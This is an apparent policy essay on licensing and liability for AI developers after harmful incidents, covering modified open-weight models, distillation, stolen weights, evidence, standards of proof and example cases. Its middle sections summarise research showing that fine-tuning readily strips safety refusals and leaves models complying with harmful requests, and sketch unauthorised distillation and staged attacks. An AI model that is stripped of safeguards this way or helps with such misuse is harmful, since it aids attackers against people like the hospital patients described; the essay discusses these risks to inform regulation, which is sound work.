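Someone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. The freelancer clearly increased the risk and sold the result. But if the developer's own risk assessment warned that people might remove the refusals, the developer foresaw his change, so it is not substantial. A developer that overlooked the danger could therefore find it easier to shift responsibility than one that had studied it. Its poor assessment might still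 hurt it when a court decides whether the model was defective at release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, avoids this problem. It excuses the developer only if a third party's "substantial alteration" proximately caused the harm. The alteration must have materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risk in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, so failing to look for foreseeable changes does not protect the developer. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. The developer has to prove both the alteration and its role in the harm.

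| Test | When the modifier becomes responsible | Does $200 of fine-tuning qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3×10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | No |
| EU AI Act guidelines | More than a third of the original computing power | Not under the threshold, but possibly under the principle behind it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A change that the initial risk assessment did not foresee and that changes or increases the hazard, made outside the manufacturer's control | Only if the developer's assessment missed it |
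| FLI product-liability bill | An unforeseeable change that proximately causes the harm | Probably not |
| AI LEAD Act | An unauthorized and unanticipated change of purpose, function, design or use | Probably not, but he may be liable for intentional misuse |

For a license review, the FLI test seems the best of these, because a regulator wants to know whether the developer should have foreseen the danger. It still needs adjusting, because the bill is written to settle who counts as the manufacturer, a question suited to a lawsuit, in which somebody has to pay. A regulator can find the freelancer fully to blame and also find that the developer should stop selling fine-tuning to anonymous customers.

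Where the fine-tuning took place also matters. If the freelancer used the developer's own service, the developer ran the training, stored the altered weights and used them to answer the thief's requests. The Commission notes that in such cases control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. The developer could also have tested the altered model before switching it on, so it has a much weaker excuse than a developer whose weights the freelancer had downloaded.

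### How well do safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Whether a developer should foresee that others will remove a model's refusals depends on how easy this is, and recent experiments leave little doubt that it is easy. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, and scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. To exclude models that the tampering had ruined, it counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model had at least one such version that scored above 0.74 for compliance, including five variants that other researchers had specifically strengthened against attack.

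These are worst cases, since the researchers tried many settings for each attack and reported the most harmful result. The models were also far smaller than those a regulator would license, and a model can comply with a harmful request without giving an answer that would help a real criminal. Worst cases still matter, because a criminal needs only one version that works. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defenses often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while independent testers have found that they withstand only several hundred.

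Safeguards can also weaken by accident. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own letters and unknowingly make it more willing to answer dangerous questions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that common, harmless datasets have had this effect. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights, wrote the framework together. Under the FLI test, the clinic's routine fine-tuning would leave the original developer responsible, which seems right because the clinic had no way to know.

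Filtering a model's training data appears to give longer-lasting protection than teaching the model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, gives a model safeguards that resist tampering. Tse and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that filtered models resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched afterward, and perform as well on unrelated tasks. But they note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities.

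The experiments complicate the but-for test for open-weight models. Suppose a developer put little effort into teaching its model to refuse harmful requests, and a thief used an altered copy. If careful refusal training could have been removed just as easily, the developer's carelessness made no difference, much as better drains would not have saved the flooded land in *City of Piqua*. Careful training might have stopped a thief who used the official version, but he could also have downloaded a version that someone else had already altered. To find a precaution that would have mattered, an investigator has to look at what the developer taught the model in the first place, or at its decision to publish the weights.

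### What a regulator cannot do about open weights

If the thief had downloaded the weights and run them on his own computer, a regulator would lack three things it relies on in other cases.

The developer would have no logs, so investigators could learn what the model did only from the thief's computer, if the police found it and he had not wiped it. The thief would also have no account for the developer to close. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Researchers are working on marks that would identify a model's outputs or its derivatives, but these are harder to preserve when anyone can alter the weights.

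The developer would also be unable to recall an open-weight model. It can fix a dangerous flaw in a hosted model for everyone at once, but an update to an open-weight model helps only if people choose to install it. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that there is no way to roll back every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it.

Revoking the license would therefore stop the developer from hosting the model, distributing it and perhaps releasing a successor, but the thief's copy would work as before. SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its "full shutdown" only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Revocation could also do some harm if it kept the developer from publishing a safer version.

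A regulator could still ask the websites that host popular models to take down the altered versions, which would at least make them harder to find. It could warn hospitals about the weaknesses the model exploits. It could also impose conditions on the developer's next release, since the incident is evidence about how the developer decides what to publish. Similarly, under the framework by Tse and colleagues, if a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response must move from the developer to the wider network of hosts, businesses and defenders.

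Because few measures work once the weights are released, they recommend judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make, setting a lower danger threshold than for a hosted model, and releasing in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

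Moonshot, a Beijing developer, tried to make the model itself less dangerous. In October 2026 it announced that it had limited the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

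Whether this counts as a success depends on the baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro is somewhat less dangerous than the version Moonshot could have published, and Moonshot would make that comparison if a criminal used the model in an attack next year. The victim would compare it with the open-weight model people already had, which was much less capable of hacking.

It is also unclear how durable the reduction is. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor and different mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later training, the encouraging results on pretraining may not apply, because the base could already have learned about hacking. An attacker could also try to teach the model the missing skill. Still, a developer that measures a dangerous ability, reduces it and publishes the figures has given investigators much better evidence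 than one that only releases the weights.

### Is the release itself the cause?

Some people argue that a developer should answer for releasing a model, since it loses control at that point. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a second model bill, takes this position. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if nobody could show a defect in its model. A developer that publishes weights would answer for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or from any model derived from them, for five years.

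Under this bill, catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can be added up over 12 months and across all of one developer's models, so 100 separate attacks that each killed one patient would qualify. They would not count under California's SB 53, which requires the harm to come from a single incident. This bill exempts deployers, users and anyone else who is not a frontier developer, although they remain liable under other laws. The freelancer would owe nothing under this bill, and the developer could not reduce what it owes by blaming him.

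The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove negligence when all the evidence is inside a few laboratories. The institute also expects strict liability to make developers improve their models before release. That reason is especially strong for open weights, because the developer can act only before release. Developers also publish weights largely for others to modify, so it would be odd to let them treat a modifier as an unexpected third party.

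The argument against such a rule is that it would end open release. A developer that hosts its model can reduce its liability by watching for misuse, but one that publishes weights would be liable for strangers' crimes for five years and have no way to prevent them. That developer would also receive only a small part of the benefits, which is Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability in general. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open release: outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study how models work, hospitals can keep records on their own machines, and small companies can compete with large ones.

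Some invented figures show when each side is right. Suppose a release would bring other people $2 billion in benefits and earn the developer $50 million, with a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, so the release is worth making, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose money and would keep the weights private. If the disaster would instead cost $50 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion and the developer should not publish. Strict liability might not prevent that release, because a company that would go bankrupt long before paying $50 billion can lose only what it owns. This is a good reason to use licensing to decide on the most dangerous releases in advance.

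SB 1047 prompted a similar dispute in 2024. Ball claimed the bill would "outlaw open models". *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* replied that the bill wouldn't cover most future open models, and that most open models are derivatives, whose developers would have no duties of their own. Meta, for example, would answer for the safety of a model based on its Llama-3. This is a fair answer for small developers, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. If the few companies that train the original models stopped publishing them, small developers would have nothing to adapt.

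The two sides disagree mainly about scope of responsibility, and less about cause in fact than they seem to. Nobody could have run the copy without the release, so the release is a but-for cause of whatever people do with it, useful or harmful, unless another model would have served them equally well. A licensing statute can define the scope of responsibility more narrowly than the FLI bill does. It could require separate permission to publish weights, and reopen that permission if the developer skipped the worst-case tests or ignored their results. A developer that tested carefully and published a model with modest risks would then keep its license even if someone later misused a copy.

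Such a rule would affect only developers the regulator can reach. If American companies stopped publishing weights, a thief could still download Kimi, and American researchers would probably use it too. The AI LEAD Act's rule on absent developers would put some pressure on American businesses that build on foreign models but not on thieves.

### Models distilled from another model's outputs

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without using its weights. In distillation, it collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. Developers often distill their own models into smaller versions, which the Commission's guidelines treat as part of the original model's life cycle. Harm caused by such a version should count against the developer that made and released it.

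Distillation without permission is the difficult case. Suppose a rival company opens 5,000 accounts, collects 20 million of the model's answers in breach of the developer's terms and trains its own model on them. The rival publishes that model without safeguards, and the thief uses it to attack the hospital.

SB 1047 would probably not have treated the rival's model as a derivative, because it defined a derivative as a copy of the original. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, by contrast, expressly includes distillation in the "chain of development", so the original developer could be liable for the whole harm unless its contribution was too remote. The rival might escape liability under the bill, which applies only to companies that have trained a model above a certain level of computing power, suggested as 10²⁶ operations. Distillation can make such a large training run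 unnecessary. The original developer could then have to pay for all the harm, even though the rival broke the rules.

A regulator would first need to establish whether the 20 million answers helped the rival's model learn to write attack code. The answers may have been mostly about customer service, and the model may have learned this skill from public websites. The rival might also have taken similar answers from another developer. Investigators would need to know which answers the rival collected and how well its model would have performed without them.

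Even if the answers made the difference, suspending the original model would not weaken the distilled one and could only prevent further copying. The harm should therefore count against the original developer only if it neglected a duty to watch for copying on this scale. Like the pharmacy that suddenly triples its opioid orders, 5,000 new accounts that send millions of systematic questions are suspicious whatever explanation the buyer gives. A developer that noticed them and kept selling has a control problem that its license should address, unlike one that closed the accounts promptly after losing a small part of the data.

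### Stolen weights

Theft has similar effects to open release, since the thief gets a copy that the developer can't monitor or withdraw, but the developer never chose to give up control. The Product Liability Directive reflects this difference. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its rules, a manufacturer should not be liable if it proves that somebody else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. This fits a model stolen before release, but it fits less well if the developer was already selling access to the model, because the product had then left the manufacturing process in the ordinary way.

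How well the developer protected the weights matters more in American drafts. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity appropriate to the model's risks, including protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would require courts to consider weight security when deciding whether a model is defective. The institute's strict-liability bill, however, has no exception for theft, so a developer could owe damages for a disaster caused with stolen weights even if its security was excellent.

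A license review should probably follow the first two. Weak security is careless because it risks theft, so the thief's crime does not excuse a developer that protected its weights poorly. If a foreign intelligence service defeated security that met every license condition, the developer has not broken its license, but the conditions were too weak, and the regulator should tighten them for every licensee with a comparable model. Suspending the stolen model would cut off the developer's customers while the thieves went on using their copy, so it makes sense only if the thieves could use the same weakness to steal an updated version.

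## How sure must a regulator be before it opens a review, suspends or revokes?

How sure a regulator must be depends on the step it is considering, because a mistaken review does far less damage than a mistaken revocation. It has to respond to a serious incident before anyone knows for certain what the model contributed. More harm may occur while it waits for certainty, such as another hospital losing its records, but if it acts on the first rumor, it may cut off millions of users because of a forged screenshot.

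### What investigators can collect, and from whom

The best evidence is usually a transcript of the user's conversation with the model. For an AI agent, which also runs programs and visits websites, investigators need much more. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the agent's instructions, the pages and files it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the errors it met. Investigators also need to know the exact version of the model and what the developer had recently changed. The written reasoning may contain a plan, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

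No single company holds all of this. In the hospital case, the developer would have the requests that reached its servers, the freelancer would have his customers' payments, and the finished program would be on the thief's computer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered downstream attribution. NVIDIA, for example, puts watermarks in outputs so that others can trace them to its models.

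| Evidence | Who holds it for a hosted model | What exists for an open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Developer, cloud company or deployer | Only what the user saved |
| Agent logs (tools, memory, reasoning) | Mostly the deployer or user | Only what the user saved |
| Devices | The attacker, until police seize them | The same, and often the only source |
| Identity of the model | Account records, or tests of the service | Tests of the copy, if police recover it |
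| Replay of the task | Needs the developer's help | Anyone with the same weights can try |
| Expert judgment | Independent specialists | The same, with less to examine |

Logs also expire. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has since June 2026 kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days, and longer only if its automated systems flag them or the law requires it. But a hospital may take three months to notice an intruder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that even a six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone recognizes an attack planted gradually in an agent. A regulator should therefore be able to order a developer to preserve its records as soon as a credible report arrives.

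Investigators may not know which model the thief used, even if he has a receipt. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking them trivial questions many times, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100, and comparing the spread of their answers. He found that one service sold under a proprietary brand was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. For altered copies, *Stemma* (2026) describes a test of whether one model descends from another. Such tests can probably place a copy in the right family, but *TokenPrint* (2026) cautions that outputs cannot reliably establish exactly where a model came from. The tests also require a working copy to query, so they are of little use if the thief has wiped his computer.

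Investigators can show what the model contributed by sending the thief's requests to the same version of it, with the same settings and surrounding software, many times because the answers vary. If 80 of 100 attempts produce a working program, the logs are probably genuine. Investigators can then give the task to a rival developer's model, and to programmers of similar skill who have no AI. Sending the rival model exactly the same requests would understate how good a substitute it was, because a thief who got a poor answer would have rephrased his question.

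Open weights make replays easier. A developer may have retired or changed a hosted model by the time of the inquiry, but published weights remain available. It is still hard to find out which altered version the thief ran and what he typed.

### How drug regulators grade a single case

Drug regulators face a similar problem when one patient falls ill after taking a medicine. They rarely have proof, so they grade how likely the medicine is to have caused the illness. The two most common methods are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo score, according to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024).

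The WHO-UMC system is named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. An assessor reads the case and chooses one of six grades. The right-hand column gives a suggested equivalent for AI.

| Grade | A medicine | A model incident |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains a well-defined reaction, and it responds plausibly when the patient stops the drug; if necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again | Full logs connect the output to the harm, the attacker had no other source, and replays reproduce the output |
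| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping is reasonable | Logs or devices show that the model did a key step, and another source is unlikely |
| Possible | Timing fits, but a disease or another drug could explain the reaction | The model did relevant work, but the attacker may have used something else |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The attacker apparently had the program before he used the model |
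| Conditional | Assessors need or are examining more data | Investigators are still examining logs or devices |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it | The logs have expired and the devices are blank |

The Naranjo method replaces the overall judgment with ten questions, each worth a few points. Totals run from −4 to 13, according to *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System*. A score of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means probably, 1 to 4 possibly, and anything lower is doubtful.

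Suppose a patient develops a rash the day after starting an antibiotic. Earlier reports describe the same reaction (1 point), the rash came after the drug (2), it faded when she stopped (1), and nothing else could have caused it (2). If the remaining answers are all unknown, the total is 6, or "probable". If she had also changed her soap that week, and the soap could have caused the rash by itself, the last answer would score −1 instead of 2, and the total would fall to 3, or "possible".

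A points system doesn't guarantee that assessors will agree, even if it looks more objective. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which four specialists graded 48 suspected reactions. For each case, two used the WHO-UMC system and two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The WHO-UMC pairs chose the same grade in 34 cases, and the Liverpool pairs in only 22. One specialist tended to choose "probable" and another "unlikely", whichever method they used. An AI regulator should probably have at least two people grade each incident separately before they discuss it, and publish how often they disagree.

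### Where the comparison with medicine fails

For the hospital attack, full logs and the thief's five months of failure would support a grade of at least "probable". The grade concerns whether the model contributed to the attack, so it isn't lowered by the possibility that the thief could have succeeded with a rival's model. Similarly, a drug that a patient never took is not an alternative explanation for a rash. The grades therefore fit the NESS and substantial-factor tests better than they fit a but-for test that counts rivals' models.

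A doctor can check whether a drug is causing harm by stopping it and seeing whether the patient recovers. Closing the thief's account isn't a similar check, because the hospital's records stay locked whether or not the model contributed to the harm. A replay is the nearest equivalent to giving the drug again, but it tests only the model, because nobody can return the thief to what he knew before he used the model.

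The causes of an attack usually work together, whereas an assessor grading a drug reaction is mostly choosing between rival explanations. The Naranjo method's question about other causes covers only those that could have produced the reaction on their own. An official who overlooked this might lower the model's score because the thief was malicious or the hospital careless, although neither fact makes it less likely that the model contributed. The method also assesses one drug at a time, so it is poorly suited to an attack involving three models.

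Past cases are also a weaker guide for AI models than for drugs. Every tablet of an antibiotic is the same, but a developer may change a hosted model several times a year, so last spring's incident may have involved a weakness that no longer exists. People who misuse a model may also try to hide which one they used, while patients rarely try to deceive their doctors about which drug caused a rash.

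Drug regulators rarely act on one case. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* says that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one report. The center then assesses the series of cases with the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list of considerations that includes the strength and consistency of an association. An AI regulator could often wait for several scams or minor break-ins and assess them together, but it could not reasonably wait for a second engineered pathogen.

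### Who has to prove what?

In the United States, an agency normally needs a preponderance of the evidence, the more-likely-than-not standard of civil suits, to take away a license. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981). The commission had found that a mutual fund manager broke fraud and reporting rules, and had permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe penalty required "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress had chosen the preponderance standard for formal agency hearings in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order.

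Congress could set a higher standard of proof for AI licenses. If it did not, and the licensing law called for formal hearings, a regulator could revoke a license on evidence that the grounds for revocation were only slightly more likely than not to be true. The severity of the penalty still mattered in *Steadman*, because the appeals court had sent the case back for the commission to explain "why lesser sanctions will not suffice". An AI regulator that revoked a license might similarly have to explain why it did not just restrict one capability to vetted customers.

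The wording of the ground for revocation matters at least as much as the standard of proof. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a model caused a disaster. They lose if they have to show that the model probably caused serious harm. But they may win if the ground is that the model poses an unreasonable risk, because they only have to show that a risk of that size probably exists.

The same act's rule on written notice and a chance to fix the problem applies before proceedings begin (5 U.S.C. § 558(c), published by GovInfo). The notice must describe the facts or conduct that may justify the action. Federal rules give explosives dealers 15 days to respond, according to *Opportunity for compliance* from ATF, the bureau that licenses them.

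This procedure works well when a developer has left a known bypass open, because the developer can close it within the 15 days. It works badly when the only ground is that someone died, because the developer has nothing to correct. The explosives rules require officials who use an exception to the notice rule, such as the one for willful violations, to allege it in the notice of revocation, and an AI statute should do the same. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticizes the June export order for involving "no due process for the affected company" and calls this a serious problem even if the order was justified.

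European courts will soon have a different way of dealing with weak evidence. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, following a recent correction to its text that the law firm Reed Smith describes. The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But in the text adopted by the Council of the EU, a court must presume the causal link in two situations:

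- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- The victim would face excessive difficulty in proving the link, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that it is likely.

A court must also presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the compliance service DataGuidance, a victim of an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to show excessive difficulty. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes.

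One presumption can support another. If the developer withheld its logs after the hospital attack, a court would presume the model was defective. If such attacks are typical of a model with weak safeguards, the court would then presume the defect caused the harm. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply these rules.

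A licensing statute should borrow such presumptions cautiously. A mistaken revocation harms the model's users as well as its developer, whereas a mistaken presumption in a damages suit costs the developer money. A presumption would be easier to defend as a basis for opening a review or requiring better records than for revoking a license.

### A formula for acting under doubt

A simple formula from decision theory makes the link between certainty and consequences explicit. Let p be the chance that the model has a weakness that will do serious harm unless the regulator takes a particular step. Let C be the cost of taking the step when there is no such weakness, and L the loss from not taking it when there is. If the regulator acts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it does not act, the expected cost is p × L. It should act when

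p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the regulator should act when

p > C / (C + L).

The figures below are invented, and only the ratio of C to L in each row affects the threshold.

| Step | C | L | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the developer to preserve logs | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Open a review | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Suspend for 30 days | 8 | 12 | 40% |
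| Revoke | 30 | 20 | 60% |

At a threshold of 10%, up to nine in ten reviews could end without any action. That would not mean the regulator had been careless, because an unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed danger.

The probability in this formula, p, is different from the probability of causation. It can be low even if the model certainly caused a past attack, because the developer may since have fixed the flaw. L counts only the harm that the step would prevent. If most attackers would switch to a rival's model after a revocation, L might be 2 instead of 20, and the threshold would rise to 30/32, or 94%. If a narrower condition would prevent 15 of the 20 units of harm, only the remaining 5 count towards revocation, and the threshold is 30/35, or 86%. This is a numerical version of the question about lesser sanctions in *Steadman*.

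The thresholds also differ from the legal standard. With these figures, a regulator that was 55% sure could lawfully revoke a license under a preponderance standard, but should not. A regulator that was 45% sure should suspend the model, but could not lawfully do so if the statute required it to show that the weakness probably exists. Congress could fix the suspension problem by allowing a short suspension, followed by a prompt hearing, when the risk is substantial.

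The most serious objection is that officials can get any answer they like by choosing L. If they imagine a pandemic and set L at 2,970, the threshold for revocation falls to 1%, and almost any suspicion would justify it. A cap on L would be arbitrary, because some dangers may really be that bad. A better protection is to publish ranges for C and L for each type of incident before officials know which company they will be judging.

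The formula also treats each decision as final, though a regulator can wait for more evidence. If the police will finish examining the thief's laptop on Friday, a regulator that is 50% sure on Monday might do better to restrict the model's hacking abilities until then and decide whether to revoke the license afterwards.

### Could harm be only evidence that safeguards failed?

Under one proposal, a regulator could act against a license only on the ground that the developer's safeguards were inadequate, and a harm would matter only as evidence of that. This would avoid much of the dispute over causation. Drug distributors already lose their registrations on a similar basis. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to another precedent in nuclear law, which makes operators liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate.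 The paper proposes applying the same principle to AI companies, although it concerns liability rather than licenses.

How much a regulator can learn about a developer's safeguards from one incident depends on how often careful developers have incidents. Suppose officials think that 5% of small developers have poor safeguards. In a given year, 30% of those developers and 10% of the careful ones have a serious incident. Of 1,000 small developers, 110 would then have an incident, 15 with poor safeguards and 95 with good ones. The chance that a developer has poor safeguards, given that it has had an incident, is 15 out of 110, or about 14%. If poor safeguards are the weakness at issue, that is high enough to open a review at the 10% threshold, but far too low to revoke the license.

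The review might then find that the thief's trick had circulated on public forums for months and the developer had done nothing. If such neglect is 20 times as common among developers with poor safeguards as among other developers, the chance that this developer's safeguards were poor rises to about 76%. That is above the threshold for revocation, and most of the evidence would have come from the review rather than from the harm itself.

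The proposal removes the substitution problem from the finding of fault, because a failed safeguard is equally bad whether or not the user could have quickly switched to a rival's model. The proposal also fits the notice rule, because the developer has something to fix, and it lets a regulator act on a near miss.

But it does not remove causation completely. An incident is evidence about a safeguard only if the model gave help that the safeguard should have blocked. If the thief bought his program from another criminal and used the model to correct his spelling, the patient's death is not evidence about the developer's controls. Officials would still have to establish that the model gave such help, but they could do so without asking what would have happened otherwise. They would have to return to the substitution question when choosing a remedy, because the answer affects L.

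Such a law needs to give officials clear power to act on what they find. Bullock criticizes the draft Great American AI Act for letting auditors assess a developer's precautions without making clear what would happen if those precautions were inadequate. The law also needs some test of seriousness, since users get past minor safeguards every day, and it still needs the separate ground for models that no existing safeguard can make safe. With those additions, the proposal seems better than a rule that makes causing harm a ground in itself.

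### Why popular models appear in more incidents

A model with a billion users will appear in more crimes than one with a million, even if its safeguards are better. Suppose a developer with a billion users could expect five serious incidents a year with good safeguards and 15 with poor ones. At least one incident is almost certain either way, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about the safeguards from a single incident, but a lot from 15.

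Officials should therefore compare the number of incidents per user. If model A has a billion users and 40 incidents, and model B has 20 million users and four incidents, B's rate is five times as high. At A's rate, B would have had 0.8 incidents on average, and the chance of four or more would be below 1% if incidents occur independently. A single incident for B would be unsurprising, because even at A's rate the chance of at least one is 55%.

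Incidents per user can be the wrong measure. If B is a programming tool popular with security testers, it may receive far more hacking requests per user, and officials should compare incidents per thousand hacking requests. Better reporting can also make a careful developer look worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so the number of incidents recorded depends partly on how easy it is to report one.

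Total harm still matters for deciding what to do first. A safeguard that halves incidents would prevent 20 incidents with model A and only two with model B. But suspending A would disrupt 50 times as many people as suspending B. Both C and L therefore grow with the number of users, so the threshold for suspension may hardly change. The cost of building a new safeguard grows much less with the number of users, so regulators can justify requiring one for a popular model on weaker evidence.

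### Staged attacks

If a regulator can suspend a developer's license over a serious harm, someone may cause one to trigger a suspension. A competitor, or an investor who has bet against the developer's shares, could have the model rewrite ransomware he already has, use it to attack a small clinic and make sure the police find the conversation. The logs would be genuine and would show the model writing the program that did the damage.

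The model would count as a cause under a loose substantial-factor test. Investigators could rule it out under the but-for test only if they found the older program. They should therefore examine devices and payments even when the logs seem conclusive, and be suspicious if an otherwise skilled attacker made no effort to hide his account. This is a weak clue on its own, because some real criminals are careless.

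The incentive to stage an attack is strongest when suspension is automatic. It is much weaker when the regulator acts only on failed safeguards, because the culprit would have to find a real weakness and the usual result would be an order to fix it. The developer would then be in roughly the same position as if an honest researcher had reported the flaw, although the clinic would still have been harmed. A competitor could still gain from the bad publicity, whatever the regulator did.

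### Developers that keep fewer logs

If regulators acted only on what they could prove, developers would have a reason to keep fewer logs, because investigators can use complete logs as evidence against a developer, and a developer with no logs can say that nobody knows what its model did.

Developers already have commercial reasons to retain less customer data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two companies' policies as a point of rivalry. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests, and it applied the rule even to business customers whose data it had not previously retained. In August, OpenAI announced a system that would detect patterns across requests without retaining their content. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*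 (2026), the customer would control the content, and OpenAI would see only the category and severity of an alert.

Anthropic has since partly given way. It says that, in phases from fall 2026, it is introducing an option for organizations to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, in the trade publication CX Today, attributes the change to pressure from business customers.

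These customers have good reasons to want zero-retention agreements. A hospital may not want an AI company to hold its patients' records, and stored conversations are a target for thieves. Evidence in a customer's own storage can be adequate if the customer is the victim or an honest deployer, but a customer who is the suspect can delete the evidence or refuse to share it. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting zero-retention agreements to customers who meet strict criteria, which would reduce this risk.

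A license could require the developer or another party to keep the records, which the regulator would need a legal order to read. If required records were missing, officials could presume against the developer, as the DEA did with Masters Pharmaceutical, unless the developer had a good explanation, such as a customer unexpectedly deleting them. The presumption should not cover records that nobody could have kept, or every developer of an open-weight model would lose by default.

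How long the developer keeps conversations also matters. In 2025, Anthropic kept ordinary conversations for 30 days but could keep those that broke its rules for up to two years, according to Ezell and colleagues. They recommend longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those with access to users' accounts, even before anyone reports an incident. That would help when a hospital discovers an intrusion after three months, as long as the developer had recognized the setting as risky at the time of the conversation.

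## Which incidents would reopen a license under each standard?

A regulator that applied every test to the same incidents would often get different answers, even if nobody disputed the facts. Three real incidents and two constructed ones show how far the answers diverge. To produce a yes or a no, each test needs a cut-off:

- The two but-for tests require a probability of causation above 50%. One compares the model with no AI, the other with the next-best model.
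- The substantial-factor test requires the model's part to be more than trivial.
- Material uplift requires the model to make success at least 1.5 times as likely as it would be with search engines, published material and ordinary software.
- The "materially contribute" test follows California's SB 53, as though that law had been in force throughout. A more than trivial contribution is enough, but the model must also have done one of the acts on the law's list, and a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

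The 1.5 threshold for material uplift is a choice. If the law instead required the model to more than double the chance of success, then in any incident with an attacker, the material uplift standard would produce the same result as the but-for test with no AI as the baseline.

All the probabilities are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Each is the chance that an attack succeeds once somebody has decided to attempt it, except in the Hugging Face case, where nobody planned an attack.

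### A soldier who consulted ChatGPT

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an Army Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He was the only person who died, and the explosion did not kill him, because he had shot himself just before the blast, according to Fortune (2025). An earlier Fortune article (2025) reported minor injuries to seven people nearby.

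Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about buying fireworks. The sheriff called it the first incident he knew of on American soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a particular device (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI told ABC News (2025) that the chatbot had given the user information already available on the internet and warned him against illegal activities.

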